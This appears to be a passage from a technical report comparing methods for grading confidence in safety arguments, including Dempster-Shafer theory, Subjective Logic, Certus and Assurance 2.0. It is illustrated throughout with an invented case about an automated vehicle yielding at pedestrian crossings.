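| Visits: true (0.8) | true, 0.56 | conflict, 0.08 | true, 0.16 |
| Visits: false (0.1) | conflict, 0.07 | false, 0.01 | false, 0.02 |
| Visits: uncommitted (0.1) | true, 0.07 | false, 0.01 | uncommitted, 0.02 |

The entries for "true" add up to 0.79, those for "false" add up to 0.04, and 0.02 is uncommitted. The remaining 0.15 is conflict, where one source supports the claim and the other opposes it. The rule discards the conflict and divides the other three amounts by 0.85 so that they add up to one. The combined grade is a belief of 0.93, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.02.

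Dempster's rule can produce strange results when the sources disagree strongly. Lotfi Zadeh, who founded fuzzy set theory, imagined two doctors examining one patient. One is 99 per cent sure of meningitis, the other is 99 per cent sure of concussion, and each gives the remaining 1 per cent to a brain tumour. The rule concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour, because that is the only diagnosis both doctors allow. Defenders of the rule reply that this is correct if both doctors are completely reliable, since each has ruled out the other's diagnosis. But when two experts disagree this much, at least one of them is probably unreliable.

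The problem also arises, in a milder form, for a safety claim with only two possible answers. Suppose one laboratory's report justifies a belief of 0.99 that the vehicle yields at night, and another's justifies a disbelief of 0.99, with 0.01 uncommitted in each. Dempster's rule gives belief and disbelief of nearly 0.50 each and an uncertainty of only 0.005. One of the laboratories has probably made a serious mistake, but a reader who saw only this grade would think the assessor had plenty of evenly balanced evidence. The conflict of 0.98, which the rule discards, would have alerted the reader. *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory*, which sets out rules for combining safety arguments, relies on Dempster's rule, so an assessor who uses such rules should report the conflict beside the grade.

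The rule also requires the sources to be independent. If the assessor entered the results of the district visits twice, belief in C2 would rise from 0.8 to 0.95 without any new evidence. Mathematicians have devised other rules for overlapping evidence, including some that leave a grade unchanged when an assessor combines it with itself.

### Decision levels, confidence levels and two-way rules

A safety case also needs a way to carry grades from sub-claims to their parent. Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, write each link in the argument as a logical rule and measure the rule's uncertainty with Dempster-Shafer theory. An earlier paper, *Uncertainty Elicitation and Propagation in GSN Models of Assurance Cases*, argues that a formula for carrying uncertainty upwards is unjustified without such a logical reading of the links.

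*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes a method that lets assessors grade a claim without entering belief masses themselves. They choose one of five decision levels, from rejectable to fully acceptable, and one of five confidence levels, from none to complete. More extreme decisions require more confidence, so an assessor cannot, for example, call a claim fully acceptable while having no confidence in that decision.

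This restriction makes sense if confidence is belief plus disbelief, and the decision value is belief plus half of the uncertainty. A claim with no evidence then has a confidence of 0 and a decision value of 0.5. The decision value can reach 1 only if belief is 1, and confidence is then also 1. The masses from the district visits (0.8 for belief, 0.1 for disbelief and 0.1 for uncertainty) give C2 a decision value of 0.85 and a confidence of 0.9.

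Converting the grid's worded levels into numbers is not straightforward, because the steps between them may be uneven. Diemert reports that Cyra and Górski, who first applied the theory to safety arguments, surveyed people about such a scale and found that the step from "high" to "very high" confidence was not the same size as the step from "very high" to "for sure".

Each sub-claim has two rules. The direct rule sets how strongly the sub-claim's truth supports the top claim, and the reverse rule sets how strongly its falsity counts against the top claim. As with the link weights in the Bayesian network, the reverse rule should be strong for C1 and weak for C2, because unrepresentative scenarios do not show that the vehicle fails to yield.

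Suppose the assessor of the crossing case has these grades:

| Sub-claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: The vehicle passes the crossing scenarios. | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C2: The scenarios represent the district's crossings. | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C3: Sensor and brake faults lead to a safe stop. | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

The top claim requires all three subclaims, and the assessor gives the direct rule linking them to it a mass of 0.95. If the claims and rules are independent, belief in the top claim is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.58. Only C2 has any disbelief, at 0.10. With a reverse rule of 0.2, this adds 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 to disbelief in the top claim, leaving 0.40 as uncertainty. With a reverse rule of 1, belief would stay the same, but disbelief would be 0.10 and uncertainty 0.32. That would amount to treating a gap in the scenarios as evidence of a dangerous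 vehicle.

The method has separate formulas for a single premise, for premises that are all necessary, and for premises of which any one is enough. It also has a hybrid formula for premises that each give some support alone and more together. This flexibility requires a large number of inputs. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* criticises numerical methods of this kind because their figures are often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs". Idmessaoud and colleagues therefore offer a second version that uses ordered levels throughout instead of converting the experts' judgements into numbers.

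### Subjective Logic and counts of evidence

Audun Jøsang developed Subjective Logic from the same theory. Its grades, called subjective opinions, have four parts. Belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u add up to one. The base rate a is the probability of the claim without any evidence, often 0.5. The expected probability of the claim is b + a × u.

An assessor can calculate an opinion from counts. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, whose main subject is updating opinions with data from the road, give these formulas for r successes and s failures:

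b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

W is a constant, usually 2, that controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. The assessor who found matches for 25 of 50 street scenes has a belief of 0.48, a disbelief of 0.48 and an uncertainty of 0.04. The assessor with no data has an uncertainty of 1. Both opinions have an expected probability of 0.5, but if ten new scenes all matched, it would rise to 0.58 for the first assessor and 0.92 for the second.

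Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how probable each possible success rate is. Its two parameters are

α = r + a × W

β = s + (1 − a) × W

and its mean, α / (α + β), is the expected probability. Without evidence and with a base rate of 0.5, the curve is flat, so every success rate is equally probable. After 25 matches and 25 failures, it has a peak at 0.5, with about 95 per cent of its area between 0.37 and 0.63. Herd and Heinemann call the share of an opinion committed to belief or disbelief its first-order confidence, and the narrowness of the curve its second-order confidence. They acknowledge that ordinary probability theory can also represent this with distributions. Subjective Logic adds a compact notation and a set of operators for combining opinions.

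The grades in the crossing table could have come from the following invented counts:

| Sub-claim | Check | Successes | Failures | Opinion (b, d, u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Repeat simulated passes on a closed course | 38 | 0 | 0.95, 0, 0.05 |
| C2 | Visit crossings at random times and look for a matching scenario | 16 | 2 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
| C3 | Inject faults chosen by an outsider | 8 | 0 | 0.80, 0, 0.20 |

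C2 and C3 have the same belief for different reasons. The developer should investigate the two failures behind C2, while C3 only needs more trials.

The operator for conjunction gives an opinion on whether two independent claims are both true:

b = b1 × b2 + [(1 − a1) × a2 × b1 × u2 + a1 × (1 − a2) × u1 × b2] / (1 − a1 × a2)

d = d1 + d2 − d1 × d2

a = a1 × a2

Uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of belief and disbelief. For C1 and C2 combined, each with a base rate of 0.5, the belief is 0.76 + 0.045 = 0.805, the disbelief is 0.10 and the uncertainty is 0.095. Adding C3 in the same way gives a belief of 0.72, a disbelief of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.18. The base rate is now 0.125, so the expected probability is about 0.75, the same as the product of the three sub-claims' expected probabilities (0.975, 0.85 and 0.90).

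The assessor also needs an opinion about the step from the three sub-claims to the top claim. If the top claim has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when all three sub-claims are true, and is certainly false otherwise, its belief is 0.72 × 0.95, or 0.69. Its disbelief is 0.10 and its uncertainty 0.21. The Dempster-Shafer calculation gave a belief of only 0.58 from the same grades for the sub-claims, because it counts only the combinations in which the assessor believes all three. Subjective Logic also counts some of the combinations in which the assessor believes one claim and is uncertain about another. A threshold such as "belief of at least 0.65" therefore has no meaning until the developer names the method.

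The expected probability alone can also mislead. If nobody had any evidence about the three sub-claims, their conjunction would have an uncertainty of 1 but an expected probability of 0.125. A manager who saw only the 0.125 might mistake it for evidence against the vehicle.

For several independent sources about one claim, Subjective Logic has an operator called cumulative fusion:

b = (b1 × u2 + b2 × u1) / (u1 + u2 − u1 × u2)

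u = (u1 × u2) / (u1 + u2 − u1 × u2)

When the sources share the same W and base rate, cumulative fusion is equivalent to adding their counts. If the street cameras showed seven scenes with a match and one without, the total for C2 would be 23 successes and three failures. The fused opinion has a belief of 0.82, a disbelief of 0.11 and an uncertainty of 0.07. Dempster's rule gave a belief of 0.93 for the same two sources because it treats them as evidence about a single fact, which becomes more credible when they agree. Cumulative fusion suits the counts for C2 better, since each scene is one observation from a varied district. It treats the sources as two samples of a rate, and two samples with success rates near 88 per cent suggest that the rate is near 88 per cent.

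A weakness of opinions calculated from counts is that they don't depend on the level of performance the claim requires. Herd and Heinemann use such opinions in an argument about software that detects construction cones. The software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance, before they add some uncertainty for the quality of the data. This belief is essentially the detection rate. The same results would make it almost certain that the software meets a requirement to detect 90 per cent of cones and would all but refute a claim that it detects 99 per cent, but the formulas give the same belief in both cases.

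C2 has the same problem. If "represent" means that the scenarios cover at least 70 per cent of what happens at the crossings, the Beta distribution for 16 successes and two failures makes the claim about 95 per cent probable. If it means at least 95 per cent, the probability is only about 7 per cent. The developer has to state the required rate in the claim, and the assessor should then use the area under the curve above that rate as the claim's probability.

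Counting doubts is riskier still, because unanswered doubts can be recorded as disbelief. In *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, the research institute fortiss presents a tool that calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty from the number of defeaters that engineers have ruled out. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might fail. In the tool's example, engineers have ruled out 15 of 29 defeaters for the top claim. If an assessor entered the other 14 as failures, disbelief would be 0.45, even though an unanswered doubt is a gap in knowledge and does not show that the claim is false.

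### Certus and rules in words

The public may also misread numbers. Diemert imagines a company announcing 88 per cent confidence that its system will not harm anyone, which people could easily take to mean that it will harm someone 12 times in 100. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) introduced a small programming language that lets assessors grade claims in words and write their own rules for carrying those grades up through the argument.

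Each word stands for a fuzzy set, which is a set that a value can belong to partly. The values run from −1, where the claim is impossible, through 0, where uncertainty is greatest, to +1, where the claim is certainly true. The scale comes from possibility theory, which measures separately how far the evidence leaves a claim possible and how far it makes the claim necessary. Between −1 and 0, the claim becomes more possible. Between 0 and +1, it is fully possible and becomes more necessary. Diemert defines nine levels:

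| Level | Values that belong fully | Values that belong partly |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | None |
| Very high | 0.8 to 1 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| High | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Low | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Uncertain | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.3 to −0.2 and 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Sceptical | −0.5 to −0.2 | −0.6 to −0.5 and −0.2 to −0.1 |
| Opposed | −0.8 to −0.5 | −0.9 to −0.8 and −0.5 to −0.4 |
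| Very opposed | −1 to −0.8 | −0.8 to −0.7 |
| Reject | −1 | None |

The levels overlap on purpose. A value of 0.55 belongs fully to "high" and half to "low". Diemert reasons that two experts who would argue over 0.62 and 0.71 can often agree on a word.

An assessor could write this rule for the crossing case:

```
Top is cases
    C1 >= vhigh && C2 >= high && C3 >= high -> high,
    NOT (C1 > skep) -> opp,
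    otherwise uncert
```

Certus checks the lines in order and applies the first one that fits. If belief in C1 is at least very high, and belief in C2 and C3 is at least high, belief in the top claim is high. If the assessor is sceptical about C1 or worse, meaning that the vehicle probably fails the scenarios, the top claim is "opposed". In all other cases it is "uncertain". Strong doubt about C2 therefore makes the top claim uncertain without making it false, much as a weak reverse rule does in the method of Idmessaoud and colleagues. A reviewer can read the rule and object to it without knowing the mathematics behind it.

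Because developers can write their own rules, they can write bad ones. A sample rule in the Certus documentation makes the parent claim "certain" if belief in either of two sub-claims is very high, so the parent gets a better grade than the evidence below it. The rule is only there to show the syntax, but the language would not stop a developer from using it. Rules with thresholds can also change grades abruptly. In the crossing rule, lowering C2 from "high" to "low" takes the top claim from "high" to "uncertain" in one step.

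Certus has ready-made operations for common cases, such as "min", which takes the lowest grade. Diemert and Weber describe another operation, "fuse", in a later paper as roughly the average of the grades, while the documentation describes it as fusion in the style of Dempster-Shafer. Two independent reports graded "high" would average to "high", but Dempster's rule would give a combined grade above "high".

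The language only partly solves the problem of the two assessors who both chose 0.5, because evenly balanced evidence and no evidence both lead to "uncertain". An assessor can define a wider fuzzy set to express vagueness, and a rule can check whether a particular report exists. Neither happens automatically, so a developer who sees "uncertain" beside C2 still has to ask whether anyone has collected data.

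### "Uncertain" as a third truth value

Hafver and colleagues go further in removing numbers. They extend the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not" to carry grades of "true", "false" and "uncertain" up through the argument. A conjunction is false if any part is false, true if every part is true, and uncertain otherwise.

Their new contribution is a rule for the justification of a step. If the justification is true, the conclusion takes the value of the sub-claims. If it is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, regardless of the sub-claims. The effect of a false claim therefore depends on its position in the argument. In the crossing case, finding C2 false makes the top claim false if the developer lists C2 as an ordinary sub-claim, but uncertain if C2 is the justification for inferring street behaviour from scenario results. The second arrangement is better, because unrepresentative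 scenarios do not show that the vehicle is dangerous.

Hafver and colleagues demonstrate the rule on software that looks for cracks in photographs of structures. The top claim is that the software detects cracks as well as experts who inspect the structure up close. They suppose strong evidence that it matches experts who look at the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks on site than in photographs, and nobody has ruled that out. The top claim is therefore uncertain, despite the good test results.

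The authors considered a numerical version of their rule. If A is the argument from the sub-claims and B is the justification, it would be

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B))

This would show which doubts affect the result most, but they advise against it because the figures would look more precise than the knowledge they are based on. The formula also brings back the original difficulty, because if B is certainly false, P(C) is 0.5 whatever the test results, and a reader could mistake that for balanced evidence.

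Three values are enough to stop a developer from overlooking doubts, but not to rank them. Hafver and colleagues think nobody should accept an argument with any uncertainty left in it, so they see little need for a ranking. This standard is very demanding for a vehicle on public roads, since some doubt about rare events will always remain. Developers could meet it only by turning doubts into assumptions that they can monitor and control, or by making narrower claims.

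### What a propagation rule has to include

All these methods calculate something, but they differ in which parts of the argument the calculation covers. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, set out a scheme that covers the whole argument. It is compositional, meaning that the grade of a claim depends only on the grades directly below it and on the links to them. A developer can then revise one branch without regrading the others. The scheme requires that

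- every claim, assumption and piece of evidence has an opinion;
- every link has two opinions about the conclusion, one for when the premise is true and one for when it is false;
- every split has a stated logic, according to whether the parent needs all the sub-claims, needs any one of them, or has several sources of support for the same claim;
- an assumption that has already lowered a grade does not lower it again further up.

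The last requirement prevents double counting. Suppose C1 and C3 both depend on the assumption that the speed limit stays at 30 km/h, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that it will. Reducing both grades would multiply the parent's grade by 0.81, but the correct factor is 0.90 because the two claims share one assumption. Herd and colleagues allow a claim to remain conditional on its assumption, so the assessor can leave C1 and C3 conditional and make the reduction once, at the parent.

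In a worked example, each link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its premise is true. With no evidence, the top claim has an uncertainty of 1. With perfect evidence, it has a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14, and all of that uncertainty comes from the links. More realistic evidence gives a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21.

Some of their choices blur the distinction between disbelief and uncertainty that the notation is meant to preserve. They assume that a conclusion is certainly false whenever its premise is false, and call this conservative. The assumption is cautious about deployment, but it turns doubt about the scenarios into disbelief in the vehicle's safety. They also test how three opinions about an assumption affect the top claim. They label one of these "full uncertainty", but it has a disbelief of 1 and an uncertainty of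 0, and their text describes it as total disbelief. The test therefore does not show how the top claim is affected when nobody knows whether the assumption holds.

The other methods meet the requirements to different degrees:

| Method | Separates missing from balanced evidence | Includes doubt about the link | Distinguishes a false premise from an unknown one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network of Hobbs and Lloyd | No | Yes, through leakage and link weights | No, both only lower the probability |
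| Guiochet and colleagues | No, disbelief is always zero | Yes | No |
| Idmessaoud and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through direct rules | Yes, through reverse rules |
| Certus | Not with the nine standard levels | Only if the assessor writes it into the rule | Only if the assessor writes it into the rule |
| Hafver and colleagues | No, both are "uncertain" | Yes, through the justification | Yes |

The method of Idmessaoud and colleagues comes closest. Herd and colleagues note that it takes more work than their own single step, because it grades the link from each premise as well as the link from all the premises together. A developer who only wants to know whether a doubt remains could reasonably choose the three-valued rule instead, since it needs far fewer judgements.

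Evidence shared by several claims is a problem for any compositional rule, because the rule uses only the grades of the sub-claims and so cannot account for their common source. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their operators assume independent evidence and that real safety cases often violate this assumption, for instance when several metrics come from one dataset. They suggest representing the shared source explicitly, as a Bayesian network can, but the parent claim's grade then depends on more than the grades directly below it.

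## How does Assurance 2.0 decide that a claim is justified?

A propagation rule produces a grade for the top claim even when the argument beneath it makes no sense. In Assurance 2.0, the stricter form of CAE, reviewers must therefore accept the argument before anyone calculates a grade. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can express how much confidence a case deserves. They want reviewers to consider the support for the claims, the objections to them and the doubts that remain.

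### Five kinds of step

In ordinary CAE, a developer may connect claims in any way that seems convincing. Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step, called blocks. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) traces these blocks to an analysis of real safety cases. The table applies each block to the invented crossing case.

| Block | What the step does | Crossing example | Side claim |
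|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Yields well enough" becomes "fails to yield in fewer than one in a million encounters". | That limit is a reasonable reading of "well enough". |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Yielding becomes yielding when working as designed and stopping safely when faulty. | The two conditions cover everything that can happen in service. |
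| Substitution | Replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | "Yields in the district" becomes "passes the crossing scenarios". | The scenarios represent the district's crossings (C2). |
| Calculation | Works out a value from other values | The overall failure rate comes from the rates by day and by night. | The shares of day and night encounters are correct. |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what engineers measured | A test report supports "the vehicle passed all the scenarios in the simulator". | The report concerns the release that will go into service. |

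Suppose 80 per cent of encounters happen by day, with 0.5 failures per million, and 20 per cent at night, with 2 per million. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.8 per million, which is below the limit.

A side claim states the conditions under which a step works. It allows the developer to make the step deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if the sub-claims and the side claim are all true. In an inductive step, the sub-claims only make the parent claim likely. If W is the side claim, S1 to Sn are the sub-claims and C is the parent claim, a deductive step has the form

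(W and S1 and … and Sn) implies C

Logically, a side claim is another sub-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate because the conditions on a step are often the main source of remaining doubt, and reviewers examine them more carefully when they are stated on their own.

Written out in full, the decomposition step in the crossing case looks like this:

- Parent claim: the vehicle yields to pedestrians at the district's crossings.
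- Sub-claim: it yields when it is working as designed.
- Sub-claim: sensor and brake faults lead to a safe stop (C3).
- Side claim: in service, the vehicle is always either working as designed or has a sensor or brake fault, and a safe stop never blocks a crossing.

A reviewer can now trace two of the earlier objections to the side claim. An attacker who interferes with the software makes its first half false, and a vehicle that breaks down on the crossing makes its second half false. The developer could add a sub-claim about attacks and require a safe stop to be clear of the crossing. The police officer who waves people across is a problem for the substitution step, because the scenarios don't include such officers.

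A developer can turn any weak inference into a deductive one by adding the side claim that nothing else matters, but still needs evidence to remove the doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby defended requiring deductive steps in 2020 on the grounds that they leave doubts with "nowhere to hide". For unfinished cases, they suggested adding an unsupported side claim reading "something missing here" as a reminder of the gap.

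Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building much of a case from "assurance theories", reusable and pre-reviewed subcases on standard topics such as static analysis, so that developers need not write every justification from scratch. A theory for crossing tests would have to explain when simulator results predict behaviour on the street. That is one of the hardest parts of the case, so a shared, well-reviewed answer would be more useful than a separate attempt by each developer.

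### Soundness and defeaters

Reviewers first check that the argument is logically valid, which means that all its claims connect to a single top claim and every branch ends in evidence, an assumption, a separate subcase or an accepted doubt. Clarissa/ASCE, a tool that Bloomfield and Rushby developed with colleagues, checks this automatically. The tool doesn't interpret the wording of the claims, so it would pass a well-formed argument about the wrong crossings.

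People therefore have to judge soundness, which also requires the premises to be true. For each step, they read the written justification and decide whether the sub-claims and the side claim guarantee the parent. Premises about a vehicle are plausible rather than certain, so the conclusion is only plausible too. Philosophers call this way of reading informal arguments natural language deductivism. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt it for safety cases because they believe a step whose sub-claims merely "strongly suggest" the conclusion is either fallacious or missing a sub-claim.

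Reviewers also look for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence is too weak for the claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. For example, the lack of Saturday-night recordings undercuts C2, while a video of the vehicle driving through an occupied crossing rebuts the top claim.

Suppose a reviewer attaches this defeater to C2: "The scenarios miss situations that occur on Saturday nights." The status of C2 then depends on what the developer finds out.

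| Finding | Developer's response | Status of C2 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Investigate | Unsupported |
| The defeater is true | Record Saturday nights, add scenarios and repeat the tests | Unsupported until the work is complete |
| The defeater is false, because every situation filmed on Saturday nights has a matching scenario | Keep the record for later reviewers | The same as without the defeater |
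| The defeater is true but the risk is insignificant | Accept it as a residual doubt | The same as without the defeater |

As long as C2 is unsupported, every claim that depends on it is also unsupported. If the developer discovers that C2 is false, the claims above it are still only unsupported, whether C2 is a sub-claim or a side claim. In the three-valued logic of Hafver and colleagues, by contrast, the result depends on which of the two C2 is.

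A developer can also argue by elimination, supporting a claim by refuting its "exact" defeater. An exact defeater is the precise negation of the claim, such as "the vehicle does not yield at crossings". Bloomfield and Rushby now count this form of argument as a sixth kind of block. In 2020, they also suggested that a separate team could write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. A countercase is easier to write because it needs only one strong defeater.

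Counting defeaters is a poor way to decide when to stop looking for them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to write confidence as x|y, where x is the number of resolved defeaters and y is the total. A case with a high score, such as 14|15, may still have a serious unresolved defeater, such as the one about Saturday nights. A team that searches harder also finds more defeaters, so its score may fall even though it knows more about its vehicle.

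### Strength of evidence and the use of numbers

Evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its negation, and assessors can use confirmation measures to judge whether it does. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an analyst has a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures are ignored, so the report is weak evidence of reliability. The analyst therefore changes the claim to N successes in a row with no other failures, and checks whether the report supports it. Similarly, a developer who reran failed crossing scenarios until the vehicle passed could truthfully report a pass in every scenario. Strictly, an argument is not sound until its evidence is strong enough, so in practice reviewers judge evidence and logic together.

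Soundness has no degrees, so Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities to express differences in confidence. If a company relaxes its standard and tests the vehicle in half as many scenarios, reviewers may still find the argument sound, but they should be less confident in it. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that the absolute values mean little and that the calculation is mainly useful for comparing arguments or parts of one argument. Barrett and colleagues chose the method for a safety case about frontier AI partly because they expected comparisons to be useful before deployment. If a developer needs an actual failure rate, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating it in the claim and supporting it with statistical evidence.

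In Assurance 2.0, reviewers judge an argument's logic before confidence is calculated, so that an average doesn't hide a failed claim. Graydon and Holloway described arguments in which one very weak claim among 20 hardly affects the final grade. For example, if 19 claims have a grade of 0.95 and one has a grade of 0.10, their average is 0.91. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that with most methods, including their own, one bad claim among many lowers the result only slightly, and they rely on reviewers to reject such an argument before the calculation.

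This protection depends on the reviewers' judgement. If they accepted a claim that deserved 0.60, the average would be 0.93 and the weakness would be even harder to see. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numerical stage to expose such claims, but this requires an assessor to look at the individual grades, not just the result.

The 2025 report also includes a use of confidence that goes beyond comparison. In a "chain of confidence", the assessor estimates the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong:

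R = P × R_right + (1 − P) × R_wrong

P is the confidence that the argument is correct. Suppose the crossing argument supports a rate of one failure in a million encounters, the assessor is 90 per cent confident in it, and the rate would be 100 in a million if the argument were wrong. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or about 11 in a million. Nearly all of this risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so improving the vehicle to lower the rate the argument supports would hardly reduce it. The absolute value of P matters here, because if the right value were 0.99, the overall rate would be only about 2 in a million. This is hard to reconcile with the authors' earlier advice that absolute values mean little.

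### Which doubts may remain

A residual doubt is a defeater that the developer has examined and accepted as tolerable without removing it. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the risks from such doubts into four levels, based on how likely it is that accepting the doubt is a mistake and how bad the worst consequence would be. The examples below are mostly invented, but follow Bloomfield and Rushby's examples about tools that analyse code.

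| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt exceeds the threshold for concern. | The vehicle may ignore a police officer's signals. |
| Minor | A single doubt is tolerable, but many together might not be. | Engineers reviewed one inconclusive analysis result by hand and might have made a mistake. |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is tolerable as a whole. | There are ten such results, but not 100. |
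| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind are tolerable. | The tool complains about programming style. |

At the final assessment, only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones may remain. The developer has to remove or reduce a significant doubt by changing the vehicle or the argument. In the crossing case, the developer could enable the vehicle to recognise an officer's signals, or keep it away from crossings where officers direct traffic.

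Bloomfield and Rushby leave the threshold to the people responsible for each system. This is reasonable for a general method, but it makes the decision difficult for a vehicle. Almost any doubt about yielding could at worst lead to a death, so the doubt is tolerable only if it is very unlikely to matter. The developer needs evidence about how unlikely that is, and a doubt usually remains because such evidence is scarce.

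The logical assessment also depends on this last judgement. When reviewers decide whether the argument is sound, they ignore residual doubts because they assume these are insignificant. If they later classify one as significant, they have to treat it as an open defeater and withdraw the verdict of soundness. The four stages are a sensible order of work, but reviewers may have to return to an earlier one.

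### Can a case be indefeasible on open roads?

All these judgements serve the standard of indefeasibility, a term from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. A case is indefeasible if reviewers are confident that they have considered every credible objection and that no credible new information would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that an indefeasible case may still contain doubts, as long as people know about them, have examined them and have consciously decided to accept them. A case is no longer indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about.

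That last condition is very hard to meet on open roads. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their 2024 account mainly for traditional systems, such as flight controls and nuclear protection systems, and they deal with machine learning elsewhere. They say that justified confidence needs "near-complete understanding" of how the system works and what its hazards are. A developer can describe most of the inputs a reactor's protection system will receive, but nobody can describe most of what an automated car will encounter on a street. A large neural network is also harder to understand than a conventional control program.

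Even a large dataset can miss situations that a fleet could meet regularly. Suppose the recordings behind C2 contain 100,000 encounters, none of which involves a police officer directing traffic. By the formula for failure-free tests, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that such encounters make up fewer than about three in 100,000. A fleet with 10,000 encounters a day could therefore still meet one every three or four days. The developer can calculate this for police officers because somebody thought of them, but there is no defeater to investigate for a situation that nobody has imagined.

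Developers can make the standard easier to meet by putting the uncertainty inside the claim. A single unforeseen situation can defeat the claim "The vehicle always yields", but "The vehicle fails to yield in fewer than one in a million encounters" can remain true despite many such situations if they are rare. The side claims then have to cover how the developer sampled the encounters and whether the district will stay the same. A new tram line or a rise in electric scooter use could undermine either condition.

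The developer can also request approval for a more limited deployment. Reviewers could be confident that no credible new information would give them reason to stop a three-month trial of ten cars at low speed in daylight, even if they lacked that confidence about a permanent citywide service.

However, indefeasibility cannot currently be achieved for an unrestricted claim about driving on open roads. Developers can follow the procedure it requires: search for objections, record the answers and decide openly which doubts to accept. This is valuable, but it shows only that they have dealt with the doubts they found, not that there are no others. Two honest review teams could also disagree about whether any credible objection remains, and Bloomfield and Rushby offer no test to settle it.

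### The TIGARS project

TIGARS was a British and Japanese project on the assurance of autonomous road vehicles. Adelard worked on it with City University in London, the universities of Nagoya and Kanagawa, and the software company Witz. The project's 2020 report contains an early outline of Assurance 2.0, under the name "Assurance2". By then, Bloomfield and colleagues had trained 50 engineers in the ideas and had a waiting list of 200.

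The team used CAE to work down from claims about an experimental vehicle and up from the evidence that existing techniques could provide, and noted where the evidence fell short of the claims. In the 2019 article, Bloomfield and colleagues describe gaps in requirements, security and verification. Companies often start with a vehicle for trying out technologies and decide later what service it will provide. Until they decide, nobody can say how trustworthy the vehicle needs to be, because a fault that is tolerable in one trial car could be intolerable in a fleet on which a city's transport depends.

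The gap in verification is most serious for claims about behaviour. Researchers had developed ways to prove "pointwise robustness", meaning that small changes to a particular image do not change how a neural network classifies it. Bloomfield and colleagues object that the size of a "small" change is arbitrary and that nobody can list all the images the vehicle will meet. An attacker also has simpler options, such as covering a stop sign. Such a proof might show that slight camera noise does not hide one particular pedestrian from the network, but not that the network recognises the people who cross on Saturday nights.

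Conventional analysis was more productive, but it supports different claims. When the team checked YOLO, an open-source program for recognising objects, they found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero and places where the program did not check the data it loaded. The missing checks could give the network wrong but plausible weights, the numbers that determine how it classifies an image. Fixing such faults supports the claim that the vehicle runs the network its developers trained, but the claim that this network can recognise a pedestrian needs other evidence.

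Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggest building vehicles so that the case relies less on the network. A safety monitor is a simpler system that detects when the vehicle is close to an unsafe condition and takes over. The developer has to show that some region of behaviour is safe, still useful and easier to check than the network itself. They also have to show that the monitor notices when the vehicle is leaving this region and can bring it back.

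In the crossing case, a monitor could brake whenever the LIDAR detects an object on the crossing. The main claim would then depend on the LIDAR, the braking rule and the brakes, which engineers can test more thoroughly than a network. But if the main system uses the same LIDAR, one fault could disable both the main system and the monitor. The TIGARS team warn against assuming that the two fail independently.

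TIGARS produced only an outline of a case. Bloomfield and colleagues called building a case for an autonomous vehicle an open problem, and wrote that the lowest claims in their outline needed further research. The project therefore shows that structured argument can reveal missing evidence, but not that a developer can complete an Assurance 2.0 case for a vehicle that relies on machine learning.

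### The Warwick and Wayve framework

In September 2025, researchers at the University of Warwick and Wayve, a London company that develops driving software, published a framework for filling in such a case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that Assurance 2.0 specifies which kinds of step developers should use but not which topics they should cover. The researchers apply the framework to Wayve's AV2.0, an "end-to-end" system in which a single neural network, trained directly on data, performs all the driving tasks. A developer of such a system can't divide the argument among separate modules for perception, planning and control.

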